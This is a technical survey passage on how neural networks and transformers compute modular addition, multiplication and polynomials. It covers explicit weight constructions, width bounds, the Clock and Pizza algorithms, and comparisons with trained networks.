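A sine activation makes the construction much smaller, because adding a multiple of 2π to the sine's input doesn't change its output. In *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, Huang and Li (2025) use this periodicity to add any number m of operands with two neurons, and the modulus need not be prime. Their network applies the same input table to every operand and sums the results, so its output depends only on how many times each residue occurs, not on the order of the operands.

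In the first neuron, residue r has the weight 2πr/p. The neuron's total input is θ = 2π(s₁ + … + s_m)/p, where s₁, …, s_m are the operands, and its output is sin θ. A second neuron should supply cos θ, which equals sin(θ + π/2). Without a bias, the quarter turn has to come from the operands themselves, so Huang and Li add π/(2m) to every weight:

first neuron: 2πr/p

second neuron: 2πr/p + π/(2m)

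There are exactly m operands, so the additions total π/2 whatever the operands are. With output weights sin(2πc/p) and cos(2πc/p), the logit of candidate c is

sin(2πc/p) sin θ + cos(2πc/p) cos θ = cos(θ − 2πc/p),

which is largest at the right answer. For p = 7 and the operands 5, 6 and 4, the sum is 15, which is two whole turns plus 1. Candidate 1 scores 1, and its neighbors 0 and 2 score 0.62.

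The input weights here increase linearly with r instead of following a wave, and the activation maps this line onto a circle. A single pair of neurons has the same small margin as any other single-frequency solution. For p = 97, repeating the pair at all 48 frequencies takes 96 neurons and gives the same margin as the 384 quadratic neurons of the previous section.

The added π/(2m) is correct for only one number of operands, m. If biases are allowed, both neurons can use the weights 2πr/p, and a bias of π/2 in the second makes the pair work for every m. Without biases, Huang and Li give a network of (p − 1)/2 sine neurons, one per frequency, that works for every m unless the right answer is 0. Its output weights are also sines, and the logit of c is p/4 if c is the right answer, −p/4 if c is its negative and 0 otherwise. When the right answer is 0, every neuron outputs 0 and all the logits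 tie, so the accuracy for odd p is 1 − 1/p, or 99.0% for p = 97.

### How many ReLU neurons are necessary

For ReLU networks with the same shared table, Huang and Li prove a lower bound. A network that adds m operands mod p without error needs a width of at least

(m − p)/(p + 2).

The proof considers inputs with s ones and m − s zeros as s goes from 0 to m. The correct answer increases by one, modulo p, at each step. Along this path, each neuron's output is piecewise linear with at most one kink, so N neurons divide the path into at most N + 1 segments on which all the logits are linear. At each step, the logit of the old answer must fall below that of the new one. Within a segment, the logits of each of the p pairs of consecutive answers can switch order only once. This allows at most p(N + 1) steps within segments, and up to 2N more steps may contain a kink or have one at an endpoint.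 The total must be at least m, which gives the bound.

For two operands and p = 97 the bound is −0.96, which is no restriction at all. It rises above zero only for m > p, and even 1,000 operands require only ten neurons. The bound could not be much use at m = 2, because four ReLU neurons add two numbers exactly for any p. Let S be a + b as an ordinary integer, and give residue r these weights in the shared table:

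r, r − (p − 1)/2, r − p/2, 1/2.

The four neurons receive S, S − p + 1, S − p and 1. After ReLU, the second output minus the third is 1 if S is at least p and 0 otherwise, so the first output minus p times that difference is y = (a + b) mod p. The fourth output is always 1. The output layer can then form

c·y − c²/2 = y²/2 − (c − y)²/2,

which is largest at c = y, by a lead of 1/2. For m operands the same idea takes 2m neurons. There is no cosine anywhere in this network, which relies on the numerical order of the residues. It pays for its small width with large weights, up to 9,312 in the output layer for p = 97, against a lead of only 1/2.

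Huang and Li's guarantee for ReLU requires a width of 64·p·m^(m/2+2)·4.67^m, which is over a million neurons for m = 2 operands and modulus p = 97. The guarantee comes from an approximation to periodic functions, and they attribute the width's exponential growth in m to their method of proof.

A second theorem states that a ReLU network without biases, however wide, cannot be correct for both of two operand counts m that differ mod p. Multiplying the network's input by a positive number multiplies all its logits by that number, so the prediction stays the same. In the count encoding, the input for three ones is 1.5 times the input for two ones, so the network predicts the same answer for both, but the correct answers are 3 and 2. The same argument applies to |x| and square activations, but not to networks with biases.

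Trained networks showed the same contrast. Huang and Li trained bias-free networks of width 1,024 on sums of 2 to 19 numbers. Given enough data, the sine networks stayed almost perfectly accurate on sums of up to 811 numbers, while the ReLU networks fell to chance. Adding biases made the sine networks accurate over a wider range of lengths and weight-decay settings.

### Powers of complex numbers

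Greater width usually lets a network represent more functions. Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, analyze a network for which it does not. The inputs are the complex numbers ω^a and ω^b, with ω = e^(2πi/p), the target is ω^((a+b) mod p), and the activation raises its input to a fixed power d. The output is a single complex number:

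Σ_j v_j (w_j ω^a + w′_j ω^b)^d.

By the binomial theorem, every neuron is a combination of the same d + 1 functions, ω^(la + (d−l)b) for l = 0, …, d. More neurons change the coefficients but add no new functions. For small non-negative r and t, the network can therefore compute ra + tb mod p only if r + t = d. Addition requires d = 2, and two neurons are enough, by a difference of squares again:

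(ω^a + ω^b)² − (ω^a − ω^b)² = 4ω^(a+b).

Subtraction is a + (p − 1)b, so it would need d = p. The product ab cannot be computed with any d below p, because ω^(ab) contains all p² possible waves in a and b.

Kam and colleagues trained networks of width 128 on 39 tasks mod 97, with d from 2 to 6 and three random starts each. The algebra predicted the outcome of 584 of the 585 runs. The exception was a run on a + 5b with d = 6, where longer training with limited gradients reached zero loss. On tasks the networks could not solve, accuracy stayed at chance even on the training pairs, so they could not memorize the pairs either. An ordinary ReLU network with one-hot inputs memorized all 39 tasks.

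Much of the restriction comes from the fixed input code. When Kam and colleagues let training choose the complex number for each residue, the networks learned 38 of the 39 tasks at every d, but still failed on ab. With a trained code, each of the d + 1 terms is a function of a times a function of b, so the p × p table of outputs has rank at most d + 1, whereas the table of ω^(ab) has rank p. One-hot inputs to a real quadratic network are even less restrictive, because every neuron has its own weight for each residue. In that network, adding neurons does enlarge the set of functions it can compute, up to the lookup table with 2p² neurons.

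### The constructions side by side

In this table, "exact answers" means the right answer always has the highest logit, and "exact target" means the output equals the target.

| Activation and weights | Width | Exactness | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| x², cosines | 4(p − 1) + 1 | Exact target | Separate input tables, designed phases |
| ReLU, cosines | 512 for 99.99% at p = 97 | Perfect only in the limit of large width | Random phases, all frequencies |
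| ReLU, square-wave inputs | 256 for 98.5% at p = 97 | Perfect only in the limit of large width | Random phases, cosine outputs |
| ReLU, straight lines | 2m | Exact answers | Shared table, fixed m, large weights |
| Sine, no bias | 2 | Exact answers | Shared table, fixed m |
| Sine, with bias | 2 | Exact answers for every m | Shared table |
| Sine, no bias, all frequencies | (p − 1)/2 | Wrong only when the sum is 0 | Shared table, any m, odd p |
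| z², complex weights | 2 | Exact target | Inputs and target coded as powers of ω |

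## Constructions that use attention

The networks so far read both one-hot vectors at once. A transformer instead receives a sequence of tokens, such as a, b and "=", and represents each token by a learned list of numbers, its embedding. At the last position, an attention head scores every token, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The scores depend on the tokens, so the weights can change with the input. The head outputs the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, which are linear functions of their embeddings. A residual path adds the last token's embedding to this average, and the sum goes into a hidden layer like those in the earlier sections.

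An average with fixed weights is linear, and no linear function can compute addition mod p. The multiplication therefore has to happen in the hidden layer or in the attention weights.

### Constant attention

Equal attention scores give equal attention weights, so the hidden layer receives only the average of the two value vectors, ignoring the residual path. This is the two-layer network with a shared input table, so the cosine weights derived for that network also apply here.

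Write x, y and z for 2πka/p, 2πkb/p and 2πkc/p, and place the residues on a circle, a at (cos x, sin x) and b at (cos y, sin y). Their average is the midpoint

½(cos x + cos y, sin x + sin y) = cos((x − y)/2) · (cos((x + y)/2), sin((x + y)/2)).

The midpoint lies on a line through the center at the angle (x + y)/2, and its distance from the center is |cos((x − y)/2)|. The hidden layer has to double the angle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, do this with absolute values, using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. Absolute values preserve the midpoint's distance from the center as a factor, so the logit of c is approximately

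|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

They call this the Pizza algorithm, because the lines for the different sums cut the disc into slices.

The worked example needs four absolute values per frequency, or eight ReLU neurons with equally spaced phases, which makes it a case of the ReLU network in the previous section. The approximation is off by up to 0.17, which can change the answer when there is only one frequency. For example, with p = 59 and k = 1, every pair that sums to 3 gets the answer 2. For primes up to 53, the error is too small to change the answer.

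An exact version uses one absolute value per candidate. The dot product of the midpoint with (cos(z/2), sin(z/2)) has absolute value

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| |cos(πk(a + b − c)/p)|,

and for odd p this is largest at the right answer for every input. It takes 2p ReLU neurons. Zhong and colleagues mention this option but say that trained networks do not commonly use it.

The factor in a − b is close to zero for pairs that lie almost opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoints are close to the center. For p = 59, k = 1 and inputs 29 apart, it is 0.027. Different frequencies place different pairs opposite each other, so several frequencies together cover all pairs. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the embeddings of a trained constant-attention network to a single circle, accuracy fell to 32.8%.

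The same network contained a partial remedy. Alongside each main circle it had a second one of frequency 2k, with output weights of frequency k and a negative sign. Since

cos(2x − z) + cos(2y − z) = 2 cos(x − y) cos(x + y − z),

these waves add a multiple of −cos(x − y) to the weakening factor, and they need no activation function. Added with weight ½, they give |cos((x − y)/2)| − ½ cos(x − y), which always lies between 0.5 and 0.75. The trained network barely relied on them, however, and removing them lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%.

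With a quadratic hidden layer, the factor is cos²((x − y)/2), and subtracting ½ cos(x − y) is an exact remedy because it leaves ½ for every pair.

### Attention weights that multiply

The other formula in *The Clock and the Pizza* has no factor in a − b:

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

Zhong and colleagues call the algorithm behind it the Clock. It adds the angles themselves, by the identities

cos x cos y − sin x sin y = cos(x + y)

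sin x cos y + cos x sin y = sin(x + y),

and then scores the candidates with output weights cos z and sin z, as the two-neuron sine network does. The products on the left require multiplication, which they attribute to attention.

A head can multiply because its output is a weight times a value, and both depend on the input. Suppose a head gives a the weight ½ + γ(cos x − cos y) and gives b the rest. With value vectors v(a) and v(b), its output is

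½(v(a) + v(b)) + γ(cos x − cos y)(v(a) − v(b)).

If the values are sines, the product on the right is

(cos x − cos y)(sin x − sin y) = ½ sin 2x + ½ sin 2y − sin(x + y).

The wave in a + b has appeared before any hidden layer. For the cosine, a head with sine scores and sine values and another with cosine scores and cosine values give

(sin x − sin y)² − (cos x − cos y)² = 2 cos(x + y) − cos 2x − cos 2y.

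The unwanted waves each depend on only one input, so another head with constant attention and values of frequency 2k can cancel them, leaving exactly the Clock logits. Without that head, the right-hand side equals 4 sin²((x − y)/2) cos(x + y), which is zero when a = b. Attention cannot multiply two identical tokens, because any weighted average of two equal vectors is the same vector.

Nanda and colleagues measured weights of almost this form in their transformer. Only 0.1% to 0.4% of the attention from the "=" token went to itself, so the softmax effectively split attention between a and b. In each of the four heads, the weight on a was close to ½ plus a single-frequency wave in a minus the same wave in b, a formula that explained 98% to 99% of the variance. The softmax is visibly curved over the range of the scores, about −5 to 5, but replacing it with a straight line slightly lowered the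 test loss, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷.

However, only two of the heads computed products, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two had nearly opposite weights and nearly equal values, so their sum was close to v(a) + v(b), as with constant attention. The hidden layer had to compute the products for the other three of the five frequencies.

### From one formula to the other

Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with p = 59, mixing learned attention weights with constant ones in varying proportions. They classified the results using two measures. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings, and is close to 1 for the Pizza algorithm. Distance irrelevance is low when the correct answer's logit depends mainly on a − b. Their example with constant attention scored 0.99 for gradient symmetricity and 0.17 for distance irrelevance,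 while their example with standard attention scored 0.33 and 0.85.

The networks switched from Pizza to Clock fairly sharply as the share of learned attention rose. Wider networks needed a larger share to switch, and one network of width 1,024 was still a Pizza with fully learned attention. These results cover only the networks whose embeddings formed circles, about 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached full validation accuracy.

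Later work disputes the division into two algorithms. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examines the inputs to the hidden neurons, grouped by frequency. These inputs form the disc of midpoints if each neuron receives a cosine in *a* plus a cosine in *b* with equal phases, and a torus (the surface of a ring) if the phases are independent. In one of Zhong and colleagues' Clock networks, the inputs formed the disc, and two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds the same pattern in a Clock and a Pizza transformer.

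Across 703 networks of each type, the phases had nearly the same distribution under constant and learned attention. The distance between the two distributions was 0.034 on a standard measure, compared with 0.172 between learned attention and networks with separate inputs for a and b. This is good evidence that the hidden layer does most of the multiplying under both kinds of attention. The two kinds still differed in gradient symmetricity, with a distance of 0.78. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that some neurons under learned attention already received a wave in a + b, and they describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. Their theorem alone cannot rule out the Clock, because it assumes inputs without products.

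The algebra suggests that the two findings fit together because the hidden layer is weakest for pairs on opposite sides of the circle, where the attention product, with its factor sin²((x − y)/2), is strongest. A little multiplication in the attention could therefore flatten the logits without replacing the Pizza mechanism. Logits of the Clock form are also weak evidence about attention, because constant attention combined with a quadratic hidden layer and waves of frequency 2k can produce them exactly.

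### Exact and idealized parts

| Part | Constant attention | Attention that multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and values | Exact cosines | Exact cosines |
| Softmax | Exact, with all scores equal | Idealized as a straight line |
| Hidden layer | Exact answers with x², or with 2p ReLU neurons | Unnecessary if some values have frequency 2k |
| Residual path | A constant if the last token is "=" | A constant if the last token is "=" |
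| Layer normalization | Left out | Left out |

Zhong and colleagues' main transformers had no "=" token and gave the answer at b's position. There the residual path adds b's embedding a second time, and the symmetric formulas hold only if one ignores this extra copy. When the input ends in "=", the residual path adds the same vector for every input and can act as a bias for the hidden neurons. That bias can matter a great deal. When Nanda and colleagues removed the residual path around attention, the loss rose to 19.1, far worse than guessing.

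Both groups trained without layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard length. For a single frequency, it could remove the factor that depends on a − b by placing all midpoints at the same distance from the center.

### Proofs for softmax attention

Published proofs of correctness use softmax attention to add or route, and leave the modular step to the hidden layers. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), a single head sums the inputs as ordinary integers, up to a fixed factor. With equal scores alone, the head would divide the sum by the number of inputs read so far. To keep the divisor constant, a padding token receives a share of the attention that depends on the position. ReLU layers then look up the remainder without using cosines.

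*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer can add T numbers mod n with a number of layers proportional to log T. The hidden width grows with the sum of the prime-power factors of n, which is 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 for n = 60 but 59 for n = 59. Attention brings the numbers together and the hidden layers add them. The paper also proves that training can find such weights for sums mod 2 over a hidden subset of the inputs. That network uses a fixed periodic activation and linear attention instead of softmax attention, and its training data include the intermediate sums.

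*Partial Answer of How Transformers Learn Automata* (2025) uses Fourier transforms, so that adding b multiplies each Fourier coefficient by a phase. In its proof, the paper asserts that a constant number of layers can carry out the transforms, but does not write out the attention weights. Trained networks can divide the computation in the same way as the constructions in the proofs. In the two-layer transformer of *Assign and Add* (2026), attention selects the operands, and the second layer's value vectors and hidden neurons add them.

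No published proof appears to cover standard softmax attention that does the multiplying itself. A short argument can supply one, for a network without layer normalization. Take two heads with the same values and opposite scores, g and −g, exclude "=" from the average, and subtract one output from the other. The result is exactly

tanh((g(a) − g(b))/2) (v(a) − v(b)).

Let g(a) = ε cos x. For small ε the hyperbolic tangent is almost linear, with a relative error of at most ε²/3, and scaling the values by 2/ε restores the product (cos x − cos y)(v(a) − v(b)). A second pair of heads with sine scores and a fifth head with constant attention complete the Clock logits. The ideal logits rank the correct answer first on all p² inputs, so the softmax network does too once ε is small enough, though a small ε requires large value weights.

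### Sine activations in a transformer

With a sine activation in the hidden layer, attention only has to average the operands. Each residue r is represented by the number r. For m operands with equal attention weights, two neurons can compute the sine and cosine of 2πm/p times the average, which is Huang and Li's two-neuron solution in a transformer. The neurons' weights depend on m because, for example, two ones and three ones have the same average but different sums. The network therefore works for only one m unless it also receives the number of operands.

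Huang and Li also trained one-layer, one-head transformers on modular addition with sine, ReLU or GELU in the hidden layer. The sine networks needed substantially fewer training examples to reach high test accuracy, and the ReLU and GELU networks were still notably worse at moderate amounts of data. Their theorems apply only to two-layer networks, so the advantage of sine in transformers is an experimental result.

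## Multiplication, many operands and polynomials

Gromov's formula covers sums of the form f₁(a) + f₂(b), but not the product ab. Networks learned multiplication in training, but Gromov reported that he had not found an expression for their weights. A year later, *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (Doshi, He and colleagues, including Gromov, 2024) provided one by turning multiplication into addition. The paper also extends Gromov's formula to sums of many numbers and combines the multiplication and addition networks to compute polynomials.

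### Multiplication by logarithms

Ordinary logarithms turn products into sums, and nonzero residues have logarithms too. For every prime p there is a residue g, a generator, whose powers g⁰, g¹, …, g^(p−2) run through all the nonzero residues. The discrete logarithm of n, log_g n, is the exponent that produces n. Because g^(p−1) = 1, exponents wrap around at p − 1 instead of p:

log_g(ab) = log_g a + log_g b mod (p − 1).

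For p = 7 one can take g = 3, whose powers are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5:

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log₃ n | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

We can multiply 4 by 5 modulo 7 by adding their base-3 logarithms, which are also 4 and 5. The sum is 9, which is 3 mod 6. Then 3³ = 27, which is 6 mod 7, the same result as reducing 4 × 5 = 20 directly.

The weights follow by putting logarithms into the cosines and changing their period to p − 1:

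U[j, a] = cos(2πk·log_g a/(p − 1) + φ_u)

V[j, b] = cos(2πk·log_g b/(p − 1) + φ_v)

W[c, j] = cos(2πk·log_g c/(p − 1) + φ_u + φ_v)

The expansion into nine waves is the same as before, but the useful wave now peaks where log_g c = log_g a + log_g b, which is at c = ab. A product of powers such as a²b⁵ requires multiplying log_g a by 2 and log_g b by 5.

Because the new period is even, the cosine wave at the highest frequency, (p − 1)/2, alternates between 1 and −1 and has no separate sine wave. This frequency must therefore enter the final sum with half the weight of the others. In the exact eight-neuron design, the neurons that contain sines vanish at this frequency, and two neurons are enough. Multiplying nonzero residues exactly therefore takes 4(p − 3) + 2 wave neurons, or 378 for p = 97.

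Zero has no logarithm, so Doshi and colleagues give it a neuron of its own. That neuron has a weight of 1 for a = 0, for b = 0 and for candidate 0, and no other weights. All the wave neurons have zero weights at residue 0. Three cases follow:

- If neither input is 0, the extra neuron outputs nothing. Candidate 0 scores 0 and the right answer about 1.
- If one input is 0, the extra neuron gives candidate 0 a score of 1. The wave neurons see only the other input, and their outputs nearly cancel. With random phases and 500 neurons, the remainder is typically about 0.04.
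- If both inputs are 0, the extra neuron receives 2 and outputs 4. The answer is right, although the output overshoots the one-hot target.

Each wave should have height (2/(N − 1))^(1/3). The paper's main formula has an exponent of −1/3 instead, which would make the remainder outweigh the zero neuron's contribution.

Doshi and colleagues compared the formula with a trained network of 500 quadratic neurons for p = 97. They trained it on half the table with squared error, the Adam optimizer, a learning rate of 0.005 and a weight decay of 5. To measure how close each weight list was to a single wave, they sorted the residues by logarithm, took the Fourier transform and computed the inverse participation ratio. This is the sum of the fourth powers of the amplitudes divided by the square of the sum of their squares. It equals 1 for a single wave and 1/M for M equally strong ones. The average ratio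 over the neurons rose throughout training, and the network grokked. The ratio treats each weight list separately, so a high value does not mean that a neuron's three lists share a frequency or that their phases add up correctly.

The structure is almost invisible unless the residues are sorted by logarithm. If a complex wave in log_g a is Fourier transformed with the residues in their ordinary order, every nonzero frequency has the same amplitude, √p. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) reports that transformers used a few frequencies for addition mod 97 but all frequencies about equally for multiplication, with cosines stronger than sines. The equal amplitudes would explain the use of all frequencies, and the logarithms may also explain the stronger cosines. Since log_g(−1) = (p − 1)/2, waves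 of even frequency in log_g a do not change when a becomes −a, so in the ordinary order they contain only cosines. A network that relied mainly on even frequencies would therefore favor cosines. The paper analyzed the residues only in the ordinary order, so the explanation still needs a direct test.

### More than two operands

To add S numbers a₁, …, a_S, Doshi and colleagues give each neuron S lists of input weights and replace the square activation with x^S. A lower power fails because every term in its expansion leaves out at least one operand, so the averaging argument that rules out linear networks applies again. This limit applies to polynomial activations, but two sine neurons can add any fixed number of operands.

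With A₁, …, A_S for the angles of the input waves and C for the angle of the output wave, a neuron contributes

(cos A₁ + … + cos A_S)^S cos C.

The expansion contains the product cos A₁ cos A₂ ⋯ cos A_S, with the coefficient S!. Applying the product-to-sum identity repeatedly splits this product into waves whose angles combine A₁, …, A_S with every choice of signs. The choice with all plus signs carries the sum:

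(S!/2^S) cos(A₁ + … + A_S − C).

Its phase is zero if the output phase equals the sum of the S input phases, which is the earlier condition with more terms. For S = 2, the height is 1/2, as before.

All the other waves must cancel across neurons. There are eight of them for two operands, 43 for three and 224 for four. Doshi and colleagues use random phases, so the cancellation is again only approximate. They tested the formula for p = 23 on 10,000 random inputs, keeping the best of ten random draws, and found that the width needed for full accuracy grew exponentially with S. Based on the variance of a single neuron's output, each additional operand requires six to seven times as many neurons to keep the noise at the same fraction of the useful peak, at least up to S = 5.

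Exact networks also need exponential width, but they grow more slowly. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extend the eight-neuron design for a theorem about margins. They expand cos(A₁ + … + A_S − C) into 2^S products of sines and cosines, and obtain each product by a generalization of the difference of squares. For three factors it reads

24xyz = (x + y + z)³ − (x + y − z)³ − (x − y + z)³ + (x − y − z)³.

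In general this takes 2^(S−1) neurons per product, which gives a total width of 2^(2S−2)(p − 1).

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity but needs only S + 1 products per frequency instead of 2^S. One way to achieve this is with equally spaced phases. Every input wave in product number i has the phase πi/(S + 1), for i = 0, …, S, and the output wave has S times that phase. Every unwanted combination of signs then cancels in the sum over i. The width for odd p is (S + 1)·2^(S−1)·(p − 1)/2. For two operands, this gives six neurons per frequency, as in most of Tian's constructions.

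The table compares the three approaches. The two exact widths are for p = 47.

| Operands | Unwanted waves | Width with random phases, relative to two operands | Exact width, Li and colleagues | Exact width, Marchetti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 184 | 138 |
| 3 | 43 | 6 | 736 | 368 |
| 4 | 224 | 39 | 2,944 | 920 |
| 5 | 1,181 | 264 | 11,776 | 2,208 |

Trained networks with many operands also develop waves. Doshi and colleagues trained a network of 5,000 neurons with activation x⁴ to add four numbers mod 11, using half of the 14,641 possible inputs and the same optimizer settings as for multiplication. The network grokked, and the inverse participation ratio again rose throughout. Li and colleagues trained a network of 2,944 neurons to add four numbers mod 47, using half of the 4.9 million inputs. After training, each weight list had almost all of its Fourier power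 at one frequency, and the neurons were spread almost evenly over all 23 frequencies. Networks with three and five operands gave similar results.

Marchetti and colleagues tested the effect of width in 2,205 training runs, covering 21 moduli, 21 widths and five operand counts. The width at which the loss fell close to zero grew in line with their formula. Somewhat narrower networks found partial solutions that still performed well, but their training was often unstable. The formula gives a sufficient width but not a strict minimum, since Tian's networks for two operands use only four neurons at some frequencies.

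The two-layer network needs so many neurons mostly because it adds all the numbers in one step. Marchetti and colleagues also construct a recurrent network, which reads the numbers one at a time and applies the same weights at each step. It adds the first two numbers, then adds the third to the result, and so on. For p = 97 it needs 288 neurons for any number of operands, whereas the two-layer network needs 270,336 for ten. A deeper network can add S numbers in about log₂ S layers by adding neighboring pairs in parallel. Both constructions prove only that such weights exist, not that training finds them. In one experiment, a trained recurrent network did develop a similar structure, in which the recurrent weights mainly linked neurons of the same frequency.

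### Polynomials from expert networks

A polynomial in a and b is a sum of products, so Doshi and colleagues build a network for it from the addition and multiplication solutions, which they call experts. For example, to compute 2a²b + ab² mod 7 with a = 4 and b = 5, the network uses two multiplication experts and one addition expert. The base-3 logarithms of 4 and 5 mod 7 are also 4 and 5. The first multiplication expert computes a²b by adding logarithms to get 2·4 + 5 = 13, which is 1 mod 6, so the product is 3¹ = 3. The second computes ab² from 4 + 2·5 = 14, which is 2 mod 6, so the product is 3² = 9, or 2 mod 7. The addition expert then computes 2·3 + 2 = 8, which is 1 mod 7. The coefficient 2 needs no extra neurons, because the addition expert can multiply the frequency of the corresponding input wave by 2.

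Between the two stages, the network multiplies the logits of each multiplication expert by about 100 and applies a softmax. The addition expert's formula assumes one-hot inputs, but the random phases in the first stage leave some noise in every logit. The softmax removes nearly all of this noise and corrects the overshoot when both inputs are 0.

Doshi and colleagues tested six polynomials with three terms each, such as 2a⁴b + a²b² + 3ab³, three of them mod 97 and three mod 23. With 500 neurons in each multiplication expert and 2,000 in the addition expert, accuracy was 100% on every possible input. The outputs were still far from one-hot, with a mean squared error of about 0.0077 for p = 97, compared with 0.0103 for a network that outputs only zeros. That error corresponds to a typical deviation of 0.09 per logit, which is small enough that the correct logit, with a peak height of 1, is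 always the largest.

According to Doshi and colleagues, networks learn none of these six polynomials through ordinary training. They propose training the experts separately on products and sums and then joining them, but did not try it.

### Which polynomials ordinary training can learn

Suitable weights exist for every polynomial, even in two layers, since a lookup table can store any function of a and b. What differs between polynomials is whether a network that has seen part of the table can fill in the rest. Doshi and colleagues hypothesize that training a two-layer network by common methods leads to 100% test accuracy if the function has the form

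h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)),

where h, g₁ and g₂ are any functions of one residue. A stronger version extends this to transformers and deeper networks. Both versions formally state only a sufficient condition, but Doshi and colleagues present the form as the dividing line between learnable and unlearnable polynomials.

Multiplication fits if g₁ and g₂ are logarithms and h is the exponential, although the inner sum has to be mod p − 1 and zero needs separate treatment. No choice of functions works for p > 3 if the inner sum is mod p, because over the nonzero inputs almost every sum would occur p − 2 times, while each product occurs p − 1 times.

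To test the hypothesis, Doshi and colleagues took three polynomials of this form and added one term to each. They trained networks of 5,000 quadratic neurons on half the table. All of them fitted the training data perfectly, but test accuracy differed sharply:

| Polynomial | Test accuracy, p = 97 | Test accuracy, p = 23 |
|---|---|---|
| (4a + b²)³ | 100% | 100% |
| (4a + b²)³ + ab | 2.27% | 1.89% |
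| (2a + 3b)⁴ | 100% | 100% |
| (2a + 3b)⁴ − a² | 3.93% | 7.17% |
| (5a³ + 2b⁴)² | 100% | 100% |
| (5a³ + 2b⁴)² − b | 72.32% | 2.64% |

The 72.32% accuracy on this unlearnable polynomial probably comes from repeated entries in the table. Mod 97, the residues a, 35a and 61a have the same cube, and a enters the polynomial only through a³. Every test pair with nonzero a therefore has two duplicates with the same b and the same answer. Half the table is used for training, so at least one duplicate is in the training set 75% of the time. A network that learns to treat the three residues alike can answer those pairs without learning the polynomial. Mod 23, different residues have different cubes, and accuracy is below chance.

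Experiments by other groups broadly support the hypothesis. Kam and colleagues trained their ordinary ReLU network on 39 tasks, all of the required form. On the four nonlinear tasks (ab, a² + b, a + b² and a² + b²), the network generalized between 3,700 and 7,500 steps after fitting the training data. It had only partly learned some of the 39 tasks when training stopped at 8,000 steps.

Furuta and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence, because they varied the amount of data. They trained one-layer transformers mod 97 for up to 300,000 steps and recorded the smallest share of the table, starting from 30%, at which each polynomial generalized. Thirteen of their polynomials have the form h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)), counting ab + b and ab − b, which are products of b with a + 1 and a − 1. All thirteen generalized with 30% to 50% of the table. The other three needed much more or failed:

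| Polynomial | Smallest share of the table that generalized |
|---|---|
| a² + ab + b² | 80% |
| a³ + ab | 90% |
| a³ + ab² + b | None |

The dividing line therefore holds in these experiments, but networks can still learn some of the polynomials on the harder side of it if they have much more data. Gromov's two-layer networks behaved similarly on a² + ab + b², reaching about 97% test accuracy with 73% of the table and needing more than 95% of it to reach 100%. This polynomial factors mod 97 into (a − 35b)(a − 61b), but each factor contains both inputs, so taking logarithms does not separate a from b.

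The last polynomial in the table, n³ + nm² + m in Gromov's notation, is the standard example of failure. Power and colleagues found this failure in their original grokking experiments. Gromov reports that neither transformers nor two-layer networks generalize on the polynomial, even when trained on more than 90% of the input pairs. In his own run, test accuracy never rose above 1%, which is chance for p = 97.

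Training on several polynomials at once helps generalization somewhat. When Furuta and colleagues trained a transformer on a² + ab + b² together with a² + b² and (a + b)², using 30% of each table, it generalized on all three. The choice of polynomials may matter, since a² + ab + b² is half the sum of the other two. Training on a³ + ab² + b together with (a + b)³ raised test accuracy on a³ + ab² + b, but accuracy leveled off below 100%.

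The hypothesis remains unproved. In July 2026, Kam and colleagues described it as supported only by experiments. Their theorem does not settle it, because the theorem concerns networks with complex inputs, and those networks cannot fit even the training data for ab. Doshi and colleagues' networks learn ab, and when they fail to generalize on other polynomials, they still fit the training data perfectly.

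## Do trained networks match the formulas?

If a trained two-layer network matches Gromov's formula, each neuron's three weight lists should be waves of the same single frequency, with phases that satisfy φ_u + φ_v = φ_w. The neurons of each frequency should also have phases that make the unwanted waves cancel. Researchers check these properties by taking the Fourier transform of every weight list.

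### How close the weights are to one frequency

The usual measure of sparsity is the inverse participation ratio from the multiplication experiments. If the squared amplitude at a frequency is called its power, the ratio is the sum of the squares of the frequencies' shares of the total power. For p = 97, some reference values are:

| Weight list | Inverse participation ratio |
|---|---|
| Pure cosine | 1 |
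| 90% of the power at one frequency | 0.81 to 0.82 |
| Square wave | 0.67 |
| Independent random weights | 0.04 on average |
| One nonzero weight, as in a lookup table | 0.02 |

Published values of the ratio depend on whether k and p − k are counted as one frequency or two. Many programs count them as two, each with half the power, which gives a pure cosine a ratio of 1/2.

Gromov trained quadratic networks for p = 97 with squared error on about half the table. He used plain gradient descent and AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay as a separate step. He plots the ratio for one AdamW run, in which its average over the neurons rose during training but leveled off below the value for his formula. He attributes the gap to noise in the weights and reports that more training and more data reduce it.

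The networks trained by Morwani and colleagues came closer to pure waves. Each had 500 neurons and was trained for p = 71 on the complete table, using 40,000 steps of gradient descent. The share of a neuron's power at its strongest frequency was almost exactly 1 for every neuron in the quadratic network and clustered around 0.9 in the ReLU network. In both networks, the neurons were spread almost evenly over the 35 frequencies.

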